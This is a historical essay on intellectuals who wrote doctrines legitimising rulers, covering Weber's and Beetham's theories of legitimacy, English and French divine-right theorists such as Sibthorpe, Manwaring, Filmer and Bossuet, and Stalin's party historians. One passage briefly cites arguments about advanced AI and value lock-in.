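# Intellectuals as producers of legitimacy for rulers and regimes

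## Legitimacy, doctrine and the people who write it

Intellectuals have worked for rulers in most societies that left written records, and much of that work has been to explain why the ruler has a right to rule. At the end of June 1934, for example, Adolf Hitler ordered the killing, without trial, of the leaders of his own stormtroopers and dozens of other people. On 1 August the jurist Carl Schmitt published an article arguing that Hitler had acted as the supreme judge of the German people and that the killings therefore upheld the law. Theologians had done similar work for kings, and historians and party officials did it for communist parties.

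Some of this writing is plain flattery, but the people who produce it also draw distinctions, supply premises and work out what follows from them. A ruler who has accepted an argument may find that it commits him to something he did not want. It is an open question whether clever argument has ever improved a ruler's aims or has only made them harder to change.

### The terms

Legitimacy is the belief, among subjects or officials, that a ruler has the right to rule and that they should obey for that reason. A man shows this belief if he pays a tax because the king is the king, rather than because the collector is armed. In *How Rulers Rule with Dr. Jared Rubin*, Rubin says that he and his fellow economist Avner Greif use a definition with the same two parts, in which subjects have internalized the belief that the authority has the right to govern and that they are morally obliged to obey.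 Legitimation is claiming and justifying a right to rule, whether or not anyone comes to believe in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. The descriptive sense concerns what people believe about political authority, and the normative sense concerns whether that authority meets some standard of justification. A wicked regime can have a great deal of legitimacy in the descriptive sense, so people's belief in a ruler's authority doesn't settle whether the ruler deserves obedience.

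An ideology is a set of ideas about how a society works and ought to work. People can hold one without having seen it written down, as when a peasant assumes that kings are part of the order of things. Official doctrine is narrower. It is the body of argument that a regime endorses as the correct account of why it rules and what it may do. An example is a treatise that derives the king's powers from Scripture and is published by the king's own printer.

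An intellectual is a person whose work is to produce or interpret ideas and whose public standing rests on that work. The standing matters as much as the ideas because the ruler borrows it. A bishop's sermon on obedience carries more weight than the same words from a palace clerk. Intellectuals who write or systematize official doctrine are its theorists. The critic Tzvetan Todorov (1990) defines "intellectual" more narrowly. He argues that a thinker who becomes a minister or presidential counsellor renounces the identity of an intellectual, since the pursuit of the true and the good no longer guides what the thinker does, and that one whom the state turns into a paid spokesman has betrayed the liberty that sets intellectuals apart. This may be right as a moral judgement, but it is too restrictive as a definition because it rules out the possibility that someone could serve a ruler and still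 care whether the argument was sound.

### Weber's three grounds and Beetham's three conditions

Most social scientists who write about legitimacy start from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory, so he had to ask why people accept the claim. He found three "inner justifications" for obedience. The first is tradition, the authority of what people have always done, which patriarchs and the princes of former times relied on. The second is charisma, an extraordinary personal gift that makes others trust and follow someone, such as a prophet or an elected war leader. The third is legality, belief in valid statutes and in the competence of those who apply them, such as modern civil servants. Weber called these pure types and said that they rarely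 occur unmixed. He also said that people obey largely out of fear and hope.

Each ground of legitimacy seems to call for its own kind of theorist. A dynasty needs genealogists and theologians, and a constitutional state needs jurists. Charisma fits this pattern less well, since people who already believe in a leader do not need a treatise to follow him. But if he wants his orders to outlast him, or to bind people who feel no devotion to him, somebody has to turn devotion into rules.

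The political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that treating legitimacy as nothing more than belief invites the conclusion that rulers create it by persuading people. On that view, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor, not because anything was wrong with the system. Beetham held that a power relationship is legitimate because "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people involved. His example was British elections, in which the first-past-the-post rules increasingly gave parties shares of seats that diverged from their shares of the vote. Because the country believed in representation, the rules lost legitimacy even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

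Beetham put three conditions in place of Weber's three types, and he held that full legitimacy needs all of them, each as a matter of degree:

- **Conformity to rules.** The ruler acquires and exercises power according to established law or custom, as when the lawful heir succeeds to a throne. A general who seizes power in a coup fails this condition.
- **Justification of the rules by shared beliefs.** Rulers and ruled hold beliefs in common that support the rules. Hereditary succession has this support while people think that birth confers the qualities a ruler needs, and loses it as they stop thinking so.
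- **Expressed consent.** Subordinates, or the most important among them, do something that counts in their society as consent, such as swearing an oath of allegiance. Beetham thought that the oath binds even those who swear it out of self-interest.

Theorists can contribute to all three, but their main work is justifying the rules. According to Beetham, such a justification has to show that power comes from a valid source, that those who hold it have the right qualities, and that the arrangement serves a general interest and not only that of the powerful. Official doctrine covers almost exactly these points. Regimes claim that God, history or the nation confers their power, that the king's blood or the party's science qualifies the holder, and that their subjects benefit.

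Scholars studying theorists can keep Weber's definition of legitimacy as belief, so long as they also ask what reasons people have for believing. Beetham admitted to "some sympathy" with this position before rejecting it. But belief is what theorists are trying to produce, and Beetham's conditions help explain why they so often fail. An argument has to build on convictions people already hold, and it has to hold up when compared with what the regime visibly does. Those convictions, however, may come from the regime's own schools and pulpits. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified has coerced them into it.

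Beetham also used the word "legitimation" only for acts of consent by subordinates, not for the campaigns of the powerful. The wider sense, which includes both, is more useful here because it covers what theorists do whether or not anybody consents.

### Subjects, officials and the ruler

In modern states, a good deal of doctrine is meant for the ruler's subjects, because governments need more from a population than the absence of revolt. Beetham quoted Wojciech Jaruzelski, the last communist leader of Poland, who said in 1990 that his party had repeatedly tried economic reform and met public resistance each time, whereas a government with public confidence could ask for sacrifices. In many older states, most people owed their obligations to local lords, so the lords' beliefs mattered to the centre and those of most other people hardly did.

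The officials who carry out orders are a separate and more demanding audience. Beetham noted that regimes take special care to bind them with oaths and contracts, because so much depends on how well they perform. They are also often educated. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Who's Afraid of the Intellectuals?* (2013) relays a review of a book by the historian Christian Ingrao, who traced the careers of eighty university graduates in the intelligence service of the SS. They included lawyers, historians and philosophers, and they helped put into practice their own theories about the Germanification of foreign lands. Such men could follow and write arguments, but it is harder to say whether argument moved them. Weber thought that any ruler's administrative staff obeys for material reward and social honour as well as from a belief in his legitimacy, and that the fear of losing these rewards is the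 final and decisive tie.

Some scholars have gone further and argued that a regime's survival depends only on its officials' belief in its legitimacy. Beetham disagreed, citing Iran in 1979, where repeated mass protest wore away the loyalty of the Shah's army, since soldiers have relatives among the protesters and hear what they are shouting.

The third audience is the ruler himself, and Rodney Barker (2001), in *King John's Christmas cards*, argued that he is the principal one. The title comes from a children's poem by A. A. Milne about a friendless king who sends cards to himself. Henry III of England spent the equivalent of two years' royal income on Westminster Abbey, which only a tiny fraction of his subjects were likely to see. The carvings of the emperor Trajan's victories wind so far up his column in Rome that archaeologists study them with binoculars. To explain such behaviour, Barker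 drew on Weber's remark that fortunate people are seldom satisfied with being fortunate and need to know that they have a right to it. Beetham, who differed from Barker on much else, described something similar among slave owners. They had elaborate justifications of slavery, derived from Aristotle's idea that some people are slaves by nature, which they used to ease their own consciences and never addressed to the slaves.

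Barker's evidence has limits. He inferred a need from how regularly rulers behave this way, and most of his examples are buildings and ceremonies, which a ruler can enjoy without following any argument. A building that the public never saw might still have impressed rival nobles. He gives one case closer to doctrine, the court sermons of James I, whose listeners were privy councillors, courtiers, foreign observers, scholars and clergy. Even if Barker overstated the point, the ruler is the audience that matters most to whether doctrine can improve anything, because a theorist who persuades the whole country but not the ruler has not changed the ruler's aims.

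### Doctrine and propaganda

Propaganda can spread a message without arguing for it. In Fascist Italy the slogan "Mussolini is always right" appeared on walls across the country. It offered no premise to examine, and its success depended on how many people saw it and what they felt. By contrast, the long encyclopedia article on fascism published under Mussolini's name in 1932, much of it written by the philosopher Giovanni Gentile, contains an argument that the individual is fully real only as a member of the state, so freedom lies in the state and not in protection from it. Readers can judge whether the premise is true and whether the conclusion follows.

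The two overlap. A regime can print millions of copies of a treatise without expecting anyone to read it, and a catechism condenses doctrine until little reasoning remains. But the difference has practical consequences. An argument has to be consistent with what the regime said last year, or somebody has to explain the change. It also applies to cases its author never considered, and an official or a dissident can quote it back at the ruler, which is difficult to do with a poster.

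### Four questions for each case

A seventeenth-century bishop and a twentieth-century party secretary had little in common, but the same four questions apply to the work of both: who decided the conclusion, what the theorist added, whether the doctrine ever changed the ruler's conduct, and what happened to theorists who departed from it.

Asking who fixed the conclusion helps a reader tell an inquiry from a rationalization. To rationalize is to find reasons for a conclusion that someone has already fixed and that the reasons could not have changed. The reasons may still be good, just as a barrister who has to argue for the defence sometimes has an innocent client. But a theorist who is rationalizing would have defended the opposite conclusion if the ruler had wanted it. Dates can help identify a rationalization, because an article that appears a month after the killings it defends cannot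 have influenced the decision to carry them out. It is harder to tell when a theorist advised the ruler beforehand, or knew the ruler's mind well enough not to need instructions.

A theorist who had no say in the conclusion may still add a great deal to it, usually by turning "this act was right" into "acts of this kind are right". That general principle can do more harm than the original act. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld a conviction under the military order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in dissent that the order would last no longer than the emergency, but that once a court had rationalized it, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later authority to pick up. A general principle can also restrain rulers, since one that justifies one act may forbid another.

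Beetham argued that legitimate power is always limited. Rulers who claim authority from God have to respect religious tradition and defer to religious authorities, and rulers who claim it from the people take a risk if they ignore strong popular feeling. If he is right, doctrine should sometimes restrain rulers. Evidence for this is hard to collect because, as Beetham himself pointed out, we notice what the powerful do more readily than what they refrain from doing. The best evidence would be a case in which a ruler visibly wanted something, met an objection drawn from his own doctrine, and gave way.

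Where theorists lost their careers or lives for dissenting, the surviving texts are a filtered sample, so their unanimity is weak evidence of what their writers thought. Todorov wrote that if the *philosophes*, the critical writers of eighteenth-century France, had been firmly in power during the Revolution, all of them would have died for heterodoxy.

### Improving a ruler's values and entrenching them

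A ruler's values improve when a fact or argument he had not considered leads him to drop or correct a bad aim. They become entrenched when they get harder to revise, in this case because theorists build doctrine around them. Both can happen at once. A theologian might persuade a king not to persecute his subjects and, in the same treatise, deny that anyone may ever resist a king.

Doctrine becomes entrenched partly because officials learn it, teach it and owe their promotions to it. A ruler who changes his mind then has to overrule the people he trained. Doctrine also makes criticism more threatening, because an objection to a policy that theorists have derived from the foundations of the state looks like an attack on the state. Beetham observed that rulers take challenges to their justifying principles most seriously. A party that claims to know the interests of the working class better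 than anyone else cannot safely let workers express independent opinions, so its doctrine gives it a reason to silence the people best placed to tell it that it is mistaken.

Entrenchment is not always bad. Constitutions are meant to entrench, and Weber, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that faith in a social order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit. But whether entrenchment is good depends on the values it preserves, and few rulers have had values that nobody would later wish to correct. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that current moral beliefs may well contain terrible errors, so values that can change under reflection are safer than values that someone has locked in. The argument is about AI systems, but its premise applies generally. A mistake also does more harm the longer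 it lasts, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years.

No court theologian could offer a king anything like that. He could teach the king's heir, and the bishops who would crown the heir, that the old king's preferences were the law of God. A successor who came to doubt those preferences then had to overcome both his own upbringing and the bishops.

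## The divine right of kings and its theorists

Around 1046 BCE the Zhou overthrew the Shang dynasty in northern China. Their leaders said that Heaven had withdrawn its mandate to rule from the last Shang king because of his cruelty and given it to them. Emperors relied on this doctrine, the Mandate of Heaven, until the twentieth century, but rebels could also use it by reading floods, famines and uprisings as signs that Heaven had withdrawn its mandate again. In the fourth century BCE, the philosopher Mencius denied that killing the last Shang king had been regicide, arguing that a man who outrages justice is no longer a king. In practice, people judged who held the mandate mostly by who won, and rebels who lost were regarded as bandits. Still, the doctrine set a standard that a ruler could fail. In seventeenth-century Europe, a number of theologians and lawyers tried to construct a doctrine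 under which no subject could ever declare that the king had failed.

The divine right of kings, in the form its theorists gave it, holds that a king has his authority directly from God and answers to God alone, and that his subjects may not resist him by force even if he is wicked. Hereditary kings had long relied on what Weber called tradition, but they needed more once the Reformation gave Catholics and Protestants religious reasons to get rid of kings of the other faith.

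### James VI against his tutor

The humanist George Buchanan tutored the young James VI of Scotland, who became James I of England in 1603. In *De Jure Regni apud Scotos* (1579), Buchanan argued that kings hold their power by a pact with the people and are bound by law, and that the people may depose or even kill a tyrant. He was defending the actions of the Scottish nobles who in 1567 had forced James's mother, Mary, Queen of Scots, to abdicate and had crowned James, then one year old, in her place.

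James VI of Scotland replied in 1598 with *The True Law of Free Monarchies*. In the Bible, the prophet Samuel warns the Israelites that a king will take their sons, fields and vineyards, and James read this as a list of what subjects must endure. From Scottish legend he argued that King Fergus came from Ireland and took the country before it had parliaments or laws, so kings made the laws and did not owe their power to them. He also compared the king to a father, whose children may not rise against him whatever he does, and said that a people with a wicked king could pray and mend their own lives.

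His best argument was that even if the coronation oath is a contract between king and people, neither can rule on whether the other has broken it, because neither can be the judge in its own case. Since they have no common superior on earth, only God can decide. This is a real difficulty for Buchanan, but the argument has the same fault on the king's side, because it leaves him as the only judge of his own conduct for as long as he lives.

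English clergymen took the doctrine further after the Gunpowder Plot of 1605, in which a group of Catholics tried to blow up James and his Parliament. In 1606 Parliament required Catholics to swear an Oath of Allegiance, which denied that the pope could depose the king. Pope Paul V forbade them to take it, and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading Catholic polemicist, attacked it in print. James wrote a reply and had Bishop Lancelot Andrewes write a longer one. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez sided with Bellarmine in a 1613 book, which James ordered to be publicly burned in London.

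Bellarmine and Suárez held that God gives political power to the whole community, which then passes it to a king. They concluded that royal power, unlike the pope's, was partly a human arrangement that people could undo for a good enough reason. Many court divines replied not only that the pope had no authority in the matter, but also that power had never passed through the people. They said that a people who elected a king only chose the man, and God then gave him his authority. The dispute with Rome thus produced a general principle that could be used against subjects everywhere, including Protestants in Parliament.

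James did not always want his supporters to press the principle. When Bishop Samuel Harsnett told the court in a sermon that goods and money belonged to Caesar, and that subjects could not refuse them, Parliament was furious. James called both Houses together and said the bishop had failed to add that the goods were Caesar's according to the laws and customs of the country.

### The Forced Loan

In June 1626 James's son, Charles I, dissolved a Parliament that was trying to impeach his favourite, the Duke of Buckingham, and that had not yet voted money for his war with Spain. That autumn he demanded the money anyway, as a loan that few people expected him to repay. According to Rushworth's *Historical Collections*, the Privy Council sent gentlemen who refused to pay into confinement in counties far from their own. Sir John Eliot petitioned the king from prison, citing statutes from as far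 back as Edward I's reign against taxes and forced loans without common consent.

The statutes were against the king, so he needed a justification that they could not override. Robert Sibthorpe, a Northamptonshire vicar, offered one in February 1627, in a sermon to the judges at Northampton on St Paul's "Render therefore to all their dues". He said that the prince has the duty to direct and make laws, and that a subject may refuse to carry out a command only if it is against the law of God, against the law of nature, or impossible. Even then the subject owes "passive obedience", which means accepting the punishment without resisting or complaining. Sibthorpe made no exception for commands that broke the law of England, so a man who thought the loan illegal still had to pay it.

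Charles wanted this sermon printed with the approval of the Archbishop of Canterbury, George Abbot. Abbot refused, and left an account of the affair. He believed in royal authority, and thought Scripture supported it so strongly that it needed no flattery. But Sibthorpe had also said that subjects owe duty to princes "according to the Laws and Customs of the Kingdom", and Abbot warned that people would use this rule to refuse a loan that had no basis in law or custom. He also objected to the claim that all antiquity favoured absolute obedience in civil matters. In the Bible, King Ahab covets the vineyard of his subject Naboth, and Queen Jezebel has Naboth killed to get it. Abbot thought that Sibthorpe's words covered that case, and that they would oblige the City of London to hand over all its wealth if the king asked.

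A young courtier named William Murray visited Abbot eight times about the sermon. On the law, Charles answered that he had a precedent and would insist on it. William Laud, then Bishop of Bath and Wells, wrote a fuller reply with three other bishops, but Murray had orders to read it aloud to Abbot without letting him touch it. The printed version met some of Abbot's objections. Its passage on poll taxes was more guarded and it no longer treated the loan as a tribute, but nobody reconsidered the loan itself. The Bishop of London licensed the book, although his chaplain, who had first approved it, scraped out his own signature after a lawyer told him that he might hang for it if the political situation changed. In July Charles ordered Abbot to withdraw to Kent, and in October he transferred the archbishop's powers to five bishops, including Laud.

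Abbot complained that the court had called him in "to make that good by Divinity, which others had done". The dates support his complaint, since the demand for money came months before Sibthorpe preached. But Abbot was aggrieved and detested Laud, and his belief that Buckingham had planned the request to him as a trap is hard to check.

Roger Manwaring, a royal chaplain, went further in two sermons before the king that July. He preached them at Oatlands and Alderton, according to the title page of his *Religion and allegiance*. According to the House of Commons' later charges, which Rushworth printed, Manwaring taught that the laws on subjects' rights did not bind the king, that anyone who refused a loan or tax imposed by royal command risked eternal damnation, and that Parliament's consent was unnecessary. This is a prosecutor's summary, though the Lords thought the offences evident from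 Manwaring's own words.

Even Laud reportedly had doubts about printing these sermons. British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 3* records that the Earl of Montgomery told the House he had heard Laud ask the king to "think better of it", because much in them would be distasteful to the people. Charles ordered the printing anyway. Montgomery was speaking in June 1628, when Laud had many enemies in Parliament and his friends had a motive to clear him. If the story is true, Charles ignored an accurate warning from one of his most loyal advisers.

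By then Charles was so short of money that he had called another Parliament. It presented him with the Petition of Right, which asked that nobody should have to pay a loan or tax without an Act of Parliament, and he assented. On 14 June the Lords sentenced Manwaring to prison for as long as the House pleased, fined him £1,000 and suspended him from the ministry for three years. They also barred him for ever from preaching at court and from holding any church dignity, and asked the king to have the book burnt. The Commons had accused him of trying "to seduce and misguide the Conscience of the King". The wording was partly tact, since they could not impeach the king for ordering the book printed. But they were right about the audience, because Manwaring was a court chaplain and had told the king to his face what a king was allowed to do.

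Charles I suppressed Manwaring's sermons by proclamation on 24 June. Within weeks he had pardoned Manwaring and given him a rich parish in Essex. He made him dean of Worcester in 1633 and then bishop of St David's.

Charles did not have to defer to religious authorities in the way Beetham expected of such rulers, because the English Crown appointed the bishops and could set aside one who objected. The resistance that mattered came from landowners, who could cite statutes and withhold taxes. The sermons probably raised little money. Abbot thought that Sibthorpe's book "hath not gained the King six-pence". The loan did bring in more than £240,000, but fear of confinement probably explains that better than the sermons do. Nor can anyone show that Manwaring gave Charles any new ideas. But by promoting Manwaring, Charles showed ambitious clergymen which arguments he rewarded.

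### Filmer's argument and Locke's replies

Sir Robert Filmer, a Kentish landowner, complained in *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings* that even the best of the king's defenders conceded that men are naturally free and equal. That concession made it easy to conclude that the people had set kings up and could remove them. Filmer wrote the book before the Civil War and died in 1653. It did not appear in print until 1680, when Parliament was trying to exclude the king's Catholic brother, the future James II, from the succession, and James's supporters needed arguments.

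Filmer found a weak point in Bellarmine's claim that the multitude may change its form of government "if there be a lawful cause". He asked who was to judge whether the cause was lawful, and could see no candidate except the multitude itself. Filmer meant his own theory to remove the problem by showing that the multitude had never had any power to give.

Filmer's argument for the divine right of kings starts with Adam. Bellarmine had conceded that if God had created many men out of the earth, each would have been prince over his own descendants. Filmer took this to show that Adam was king over his children by right of fatherhood. He found confirmation in the Ten Commandments, where the law requiring obedience to kings is given as "Honour thy father". Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* that Filmer had assumed Adam's kingship and hardly argued for it. He added that Filmer had left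 out the commandment's next words, "and thy mother", and that the same reasoning would show that all power was originally in the mother.

Filmer argued that if Adam was king over his children, then nobody since Adam has been born free. Everyone has been subject to a father, who was subject to his own father, so free and equal people could never have met to found a state. Filmer also held that a father's power was as great as any king's, since Judah sentenced his daughter-in-law to death and Abraham led 318 armed men of his own household to war, both acts of a sovereign. Locke answered that a father's power over his children differs from a magistrate's power over a subject, even when the same man holds both. He defined political power as the right to make and enforce laws, and held that it exists only for the public good.

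Filmer argued that Adam's authority passed to modern kings by inheritance. In his account, God told Cain that he would rule over his brother Abel, so the eldest son inherits lordship over his brothers as well as over his own children. Noah divided the world among his three sons. When God confused the languages of mankind at Babel, he kept each family together under its own father, and kingdoms grew out of these families. Modern kings either are the heirs of those first fathers or "are to be reputed" their heirs.

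Locke's objections to this step did the most damage. Even if Adam had such authority, nothing shows that his heirs had a right to it. If they did have a right, no law of God or nature settles who the right heir is in every case. And even if some law did settle it, nobody now knows which family descends from the eldest line, so no living king can derive any authority from Adam. Locke also tested the theory against the history of the Jews, whom God might be expected to have governed correctly. By his count, they had hereditary kings for less than a third of their 1,750 years as God's chosen people.

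Filmer anticipated the problem of the lost heir. He wrote that there is always an heir, even if people have forgotten who it is. When a royal line fails, power returns to the heads of the great families, who may choose a new king, but the king's authority comes from God and not from them. Even a usurper exercises the authority of a father, since God may allow a crime for reasons of his own. This argument lets every king in Europe claim a father's authority, but it protects Oliver Cromwell as well as Charles I, because it gives that authority to whoever holds power. The alternative is to reserve the authority for Adam's true heir, but then, as Locke noted, every prince except that heir is a subject.

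In the later chapters Filmer put kings above human laws, arguing that kings existed before laws did. He accepted that the law of nature binds a king to keep his kingdom safe, as it binds a father to preserve his family. But he said that no nation lets children sue their father for governing them unjustly.

Locke thought this kind of theory was bad for rulers too. Power already feeds men's vanity and ambition, he argued, and persuading a man with great but limited power that he has a right to all the rest will tempt him to do things that are good neither for his subjects nor for himself. He referred readers to the days of Sibthorpe and Manwaring for examples.

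In the preface to *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke wrote that he hoped "to establish the throne of our great restorer", William III, who had replaced James II a few months before the book came out. But Locke evidently did not choose his conclusion to please William, since most historians think he had written the bulk of the book by the early 1680s, when such views were dangerous. In 1683 the Crown executed the republican Algernon Sidney, using his unpublished reply to Filmer as evidence against him.

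### Bossuet and Louis XIV

In France the best-known theorist of divine right was Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet, a bishop whom Louis XIV appointed as tutor to his eldest son. Bossuet wrote a treatise on politics for his pupil, and it appeared in 1709, after his death. Royal authority, as Bossuet explained in *The Nature and Properties of Royal Authority*, a section of that treatise, has four essential properties:

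- **It is sacred.** God rules through kings as his ministers, so an attack on the king is sacrilege, and subjects must obey for conscience' sake as well as from fear.
- **It is paternal.** The king exists for the public and not for himself, and he owes most to the weak.
- **It is absolute.** The king answers to no one for his decrees, no court can review his judgments, and only he may use force.
- **It is subject to reason.** The king has to govern with wisdom and judgement, and not by mere will.

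Bossuet insisted that absolute government differed from arbitrary government, and accused his opponents of confusing the two on purpose. In his later chapters on justice, he described arbitrary government as one in which subjects are slaves, nobody owns property, and the ruler's will is the only law. Under a lawful king, he argued, people are free and their property is inviolable. His example of a king who ruled arbitrarily was Ahab, who took Naboth's vineyard. Abbot had used the same story against Sibthorpe.

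But Bossuet gave no one the power to hold the king to these limits. Kings are subject to the laws, he wrote, but only as a "directive force", meaning that the king ought to obey them, though no one may punish him if he doesn't. Only the king can correct his own wrongs, so his restraint depends on his conscience and his fear of God, who will demand an account. Bossuet took that fear seriously and told kings to tremble when they used their power.

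Louis XIV's conscience sometimes troubled him. At Easter 1675 a priest refused absolution to the king's mistress, Madame de Montespan. Bossuet supported the priest and urged Louis to give her up. Louis sent her away from court, but the religious objection restrained him only briefly, and she was back within months. That year Bossuet also wrote to him about the misery of his people during the war with the Dutch, but the war went on until 1678. When Louis revoked the legal toleration of French Protestants in 1685, Bossuet did not object, and compared him to Constantine, the first Christian emperor.

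Property provides a more direct test. In 1710 Louis was considering a new tax of a tenth on all incomes and, according to the memoirs of the Duke of Saint-Simon, felt uneasy about taking so much from his subjects. His confessor consulted theologians at the Sorbonne and reported their opinion that everything his subjects owned was already his. Reassured, Louis imposed the tax. Saint-Simon loathed the confessor and heard the story second-hand, so it may be embellished. If it is roughly right, the king's scruple agreed with Bossuet's doctrine, and other theologians talked him out of it.

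### Whether divine right meant unlimited power

The historian John Neville Figgis, whose *The Divine Right of Kings* (1896) is the classic account, thought the theory's defenders held that sovereignty belongs entirely to the king and that no law can limit it. Glenn Burgess disagreed in a 1992 article. He argued that divine right was a theory about where authority comes from and why people must obey it, and that most English writers who accepted it also thought the king should rule through the common law. Men like Manwaring shocked their contemporaries because they broke with this usual view. The historian J. P. Sommerville, however, holds that absolutist ideas were common among the English clergy.

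The origin of a power and its extent are separate questions. Thomas Hobbes derived the sovereign's power from an agreement among his subjects, but according to the teaching text *Absolutism*, his king is less restrained than Bossuet's. Abbot's case also supports Burgess, because Abbot had no doubt that kings ruled by God's authority, yet lost his powers for denying that this gave them a right to everybody's goods. Both sides can cite James I. In a speech of 1610 he called it sedition for subjects to dispute what a king may do at the height of his power, but he also said that a king becomes a tyrant once he stops ruling by his laws.

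Burgess seems more convincing than Figgis about what most people believed. But Figgis identified an important feature of the theory, which is that a limit no subject may enforce depends on the king's willingness to observe it. A king who found Abbot's version of the theory inconvenient could turn to Sibthorpe's instead.

### The Seven Bishops and the nonjurors

After the Civil War and the execution of Charles I, the Church of England preached non-resistance more insistently. In 1683 the University of Oxford formally condemned the proposition that civil authority comes from the people, and burned books by Buchanan and others. When James II became king in 1685, he had reason to expect the church to obey him.

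In the spring of 1688 James II ordered the clergy to read out in church his Declaration of Indulgence, which suspended the laws against Catholics and Protestant dissenters. The Archbishop of Canterbury, William Sancroft, and six other bishops petitioned him to excuse them, because Parliament had declared that kings have no power to suspend such laws. Illegality was the exception that Abbot had found missing from Sibthorpe's list. James called the petition "a standard of rebellion" and prosecuted the bishops for seditious libel. They went quietly to the Tower, as strict passive obedience required, and in June a jury acquitted them. James had mistaken a doctrine against resisting kings for a promise to carry out any order, and so had badly misjudged his own church.

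That November William of Orange, the Dutch husband of James's daughter Mary, landed with an army, and James fled to France. Parliament gave William and Mary the crown and required the clergy to swear allegiance to them. Some four hundred refused and became known as nonjurors, from the Latin for "not swearing". They lost their posts, as did Sancroft and five other bishops. Five of the seven bishops whom James had put on trial refused the oath. They had disobeyed him when they thought his order was illegal, but they would not help to replace him because they had sworn allegiance to him and he was still alive. Sibthorpe and Manwaring had benefited from arguing for what the king wanted, but the nonjurors kept to the doctrine even when they lost their livings for it, so they at least must have believed it.

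Most of the clergy swore allegiance to William and Mary. William Sherlock, a prominent London preacher, refused at first. In 1690 he changed his mind, arguing that God gives authority to any government once it is thoroughly settled, and soon afterwards he became dean of St Paul's. His critics accused him of selling out, but Filmer had already said much the same about usurpers.

The doctrine survived the fall of James II by at least twenty years. In November 1709 the clergyman Henry Sacheverell preached non-resistance at St Paul's Cathedral, and the government, which owed its existence to the resistance of 1688, impeached him. A London bookseller published *The proceedings of the Lords and Commons in the year 1628* and described Manwaring on the title page as "the Sacheverell of those days". The Lords banned Sacheverell from preaching for three years and ordered his sermon burned. Crowds rioted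 in his support, and the government lost heavily at the next election.

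## Stalin's party historians and the Short Course

Joseph Stalin, who dominated the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953, spent seven years pressing historians for a usable history of the ruling Communist Party. He rejected most of what they gave him and rewrote the last draft himself in the summer of 1938. He was partly selecting from others' work, as Charles I did with what ambitious clergymen offered him, and partly writing his own, as James I did in his defence of kingship. The result was the *History of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (Bolsheviks)*, usually known as the Short Course. Many of the drafts survive, so historians can compare what Stalin's theorists wrote with his changes.

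The party's official doctrine was Marxism-Leninism. Karl Marx had argued that class struggle drives history from one stage to the next, and that the working class would eventually overthrow capitalism and build a classless society. Vladimir Lenin, whose Bolshevik party took power in Russia in 1917, added that workers would not develop revolutionary ideas by themselves and needed a disciplined party that had mastered Marx's theory. The Bolsheviks could not base their authority on votes. They won only about a quarter of the vote in the November 1917 election to a Constituent Assembly, shut the assembly after a single sitting, and later allowed no opposing candidates. Instead, they claimed to know where history was going. In *Classic Creation of Scientific Communism*, an article for the Short Course's tenth anniversary, the Soviet philosopher Yudin (1948) described the party as "armed with knowledge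 of the laws of the development of society" and said that this knowledge enabled it to lead the working class. If that was true, a contested election could not add to the party's authority, because the voters might be wrong.

Evidence of error threatens a party that bases its right to rule on its knowledge. If Lenin had misjudged something important, or half the leaders of 1917 had turned out to be traitors, party historians had to explain how the party could have been right all along.

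### The letter of 1931

In 1930 the historical journal *Proletarskaya Revolutsia* printed an article by the historian Slutsky. He argued that before the First World War Lenin had underestimated the danger of "Centrism" among German socialists, meaning the wish to stay on good terms with the reformists in their party. The editors offered it as a contribution to discussion.

In *Some Questions Concerning the History of Bolshevism*, a letter to the editors, Stalin (1931) protested that Lenin's relentless struggle against the Centrists was not open to discussion. He called it an "axiom" and accused the editors of "rotten liberalism" for treating it as a problem that needed further analysis. Slutsky had complained that historians had not yet found enough documents to prove that the struggle took place. Stalin answered that only "archive rats" could fail to see that a party's deeds are a better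 test of it than its papers.

That is a reasonable rule for a historian, and Stalin did cite some deeds, chiefly the Bolsheviks' break with the moderates in their own country. But he asked for a rationalization more openly than most rulers have. He had closed the question before he offered any evidence, so the evidence could not have changed the answer.

At the end of the letter Stalin criticised historians he considered loyal. He said that books by Yemelian Yaroslavsky, a veteran Bolshevik, contained errors of principle and of history, but he did not say what the errors were, so Yaroslavsky had to guess. Other professions also responded to the letter. *Letter of Comrade Stalin's "On some issues of the history of Bolshevism"* (1931), published in a Kazan medical journal before the end of the year, presented the letter as a programme of action for the medical press.

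### Drafts and arrests

Stalin wanted a simple and stirring book for party members, but for several years nobody managed to write one. Yaroslavsky, Vilhelm Knorin and Petr Pospelov produced a popular textbook in late 1935, but it did not satisfy the leadership. In *The Short Course on Party History*, Brandenberger and Zelenov blame the historians' failure on political pressure and, more tentatively, on their own convictions. The historians were orthodox Marxists who explained events by class interests, and a history full of heroes and patriots probably struck them as bad Marxism.

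The need for a party history became more urgent in August 1936, when Stalin began putting the party's old leaders on trial. At these show trials, defendants recited confessions of treason that the police had extracted beforehand. At a Central Committee meeting in early 1937, Stalin said that party members had failed to notice the enemies around them because they did not know how often the party had fought opposition in its own ranks. Ordinary members also wanted a history to help them make sense of the purges.

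In April the Politburo, the party's highest committee, told Yaroslavsky, Knorin and Pospelov to have new textbooks ready by July and August. The police arrested Knorin on 22 June. Yaroslavsky hurriedly submitted an 800-page manuscript at the start of July, and Aleksei Stetskii, the head of the party's propaganda department, reported that it was too complicated for a mass readership. Yaroslavsky scribbled objections in the margins of Stetskii's report and wrote to Stalin to complain, but he still had to cut the manuscript. Pospelov and a team of assistants then rewrote most of the book, finishing in November.

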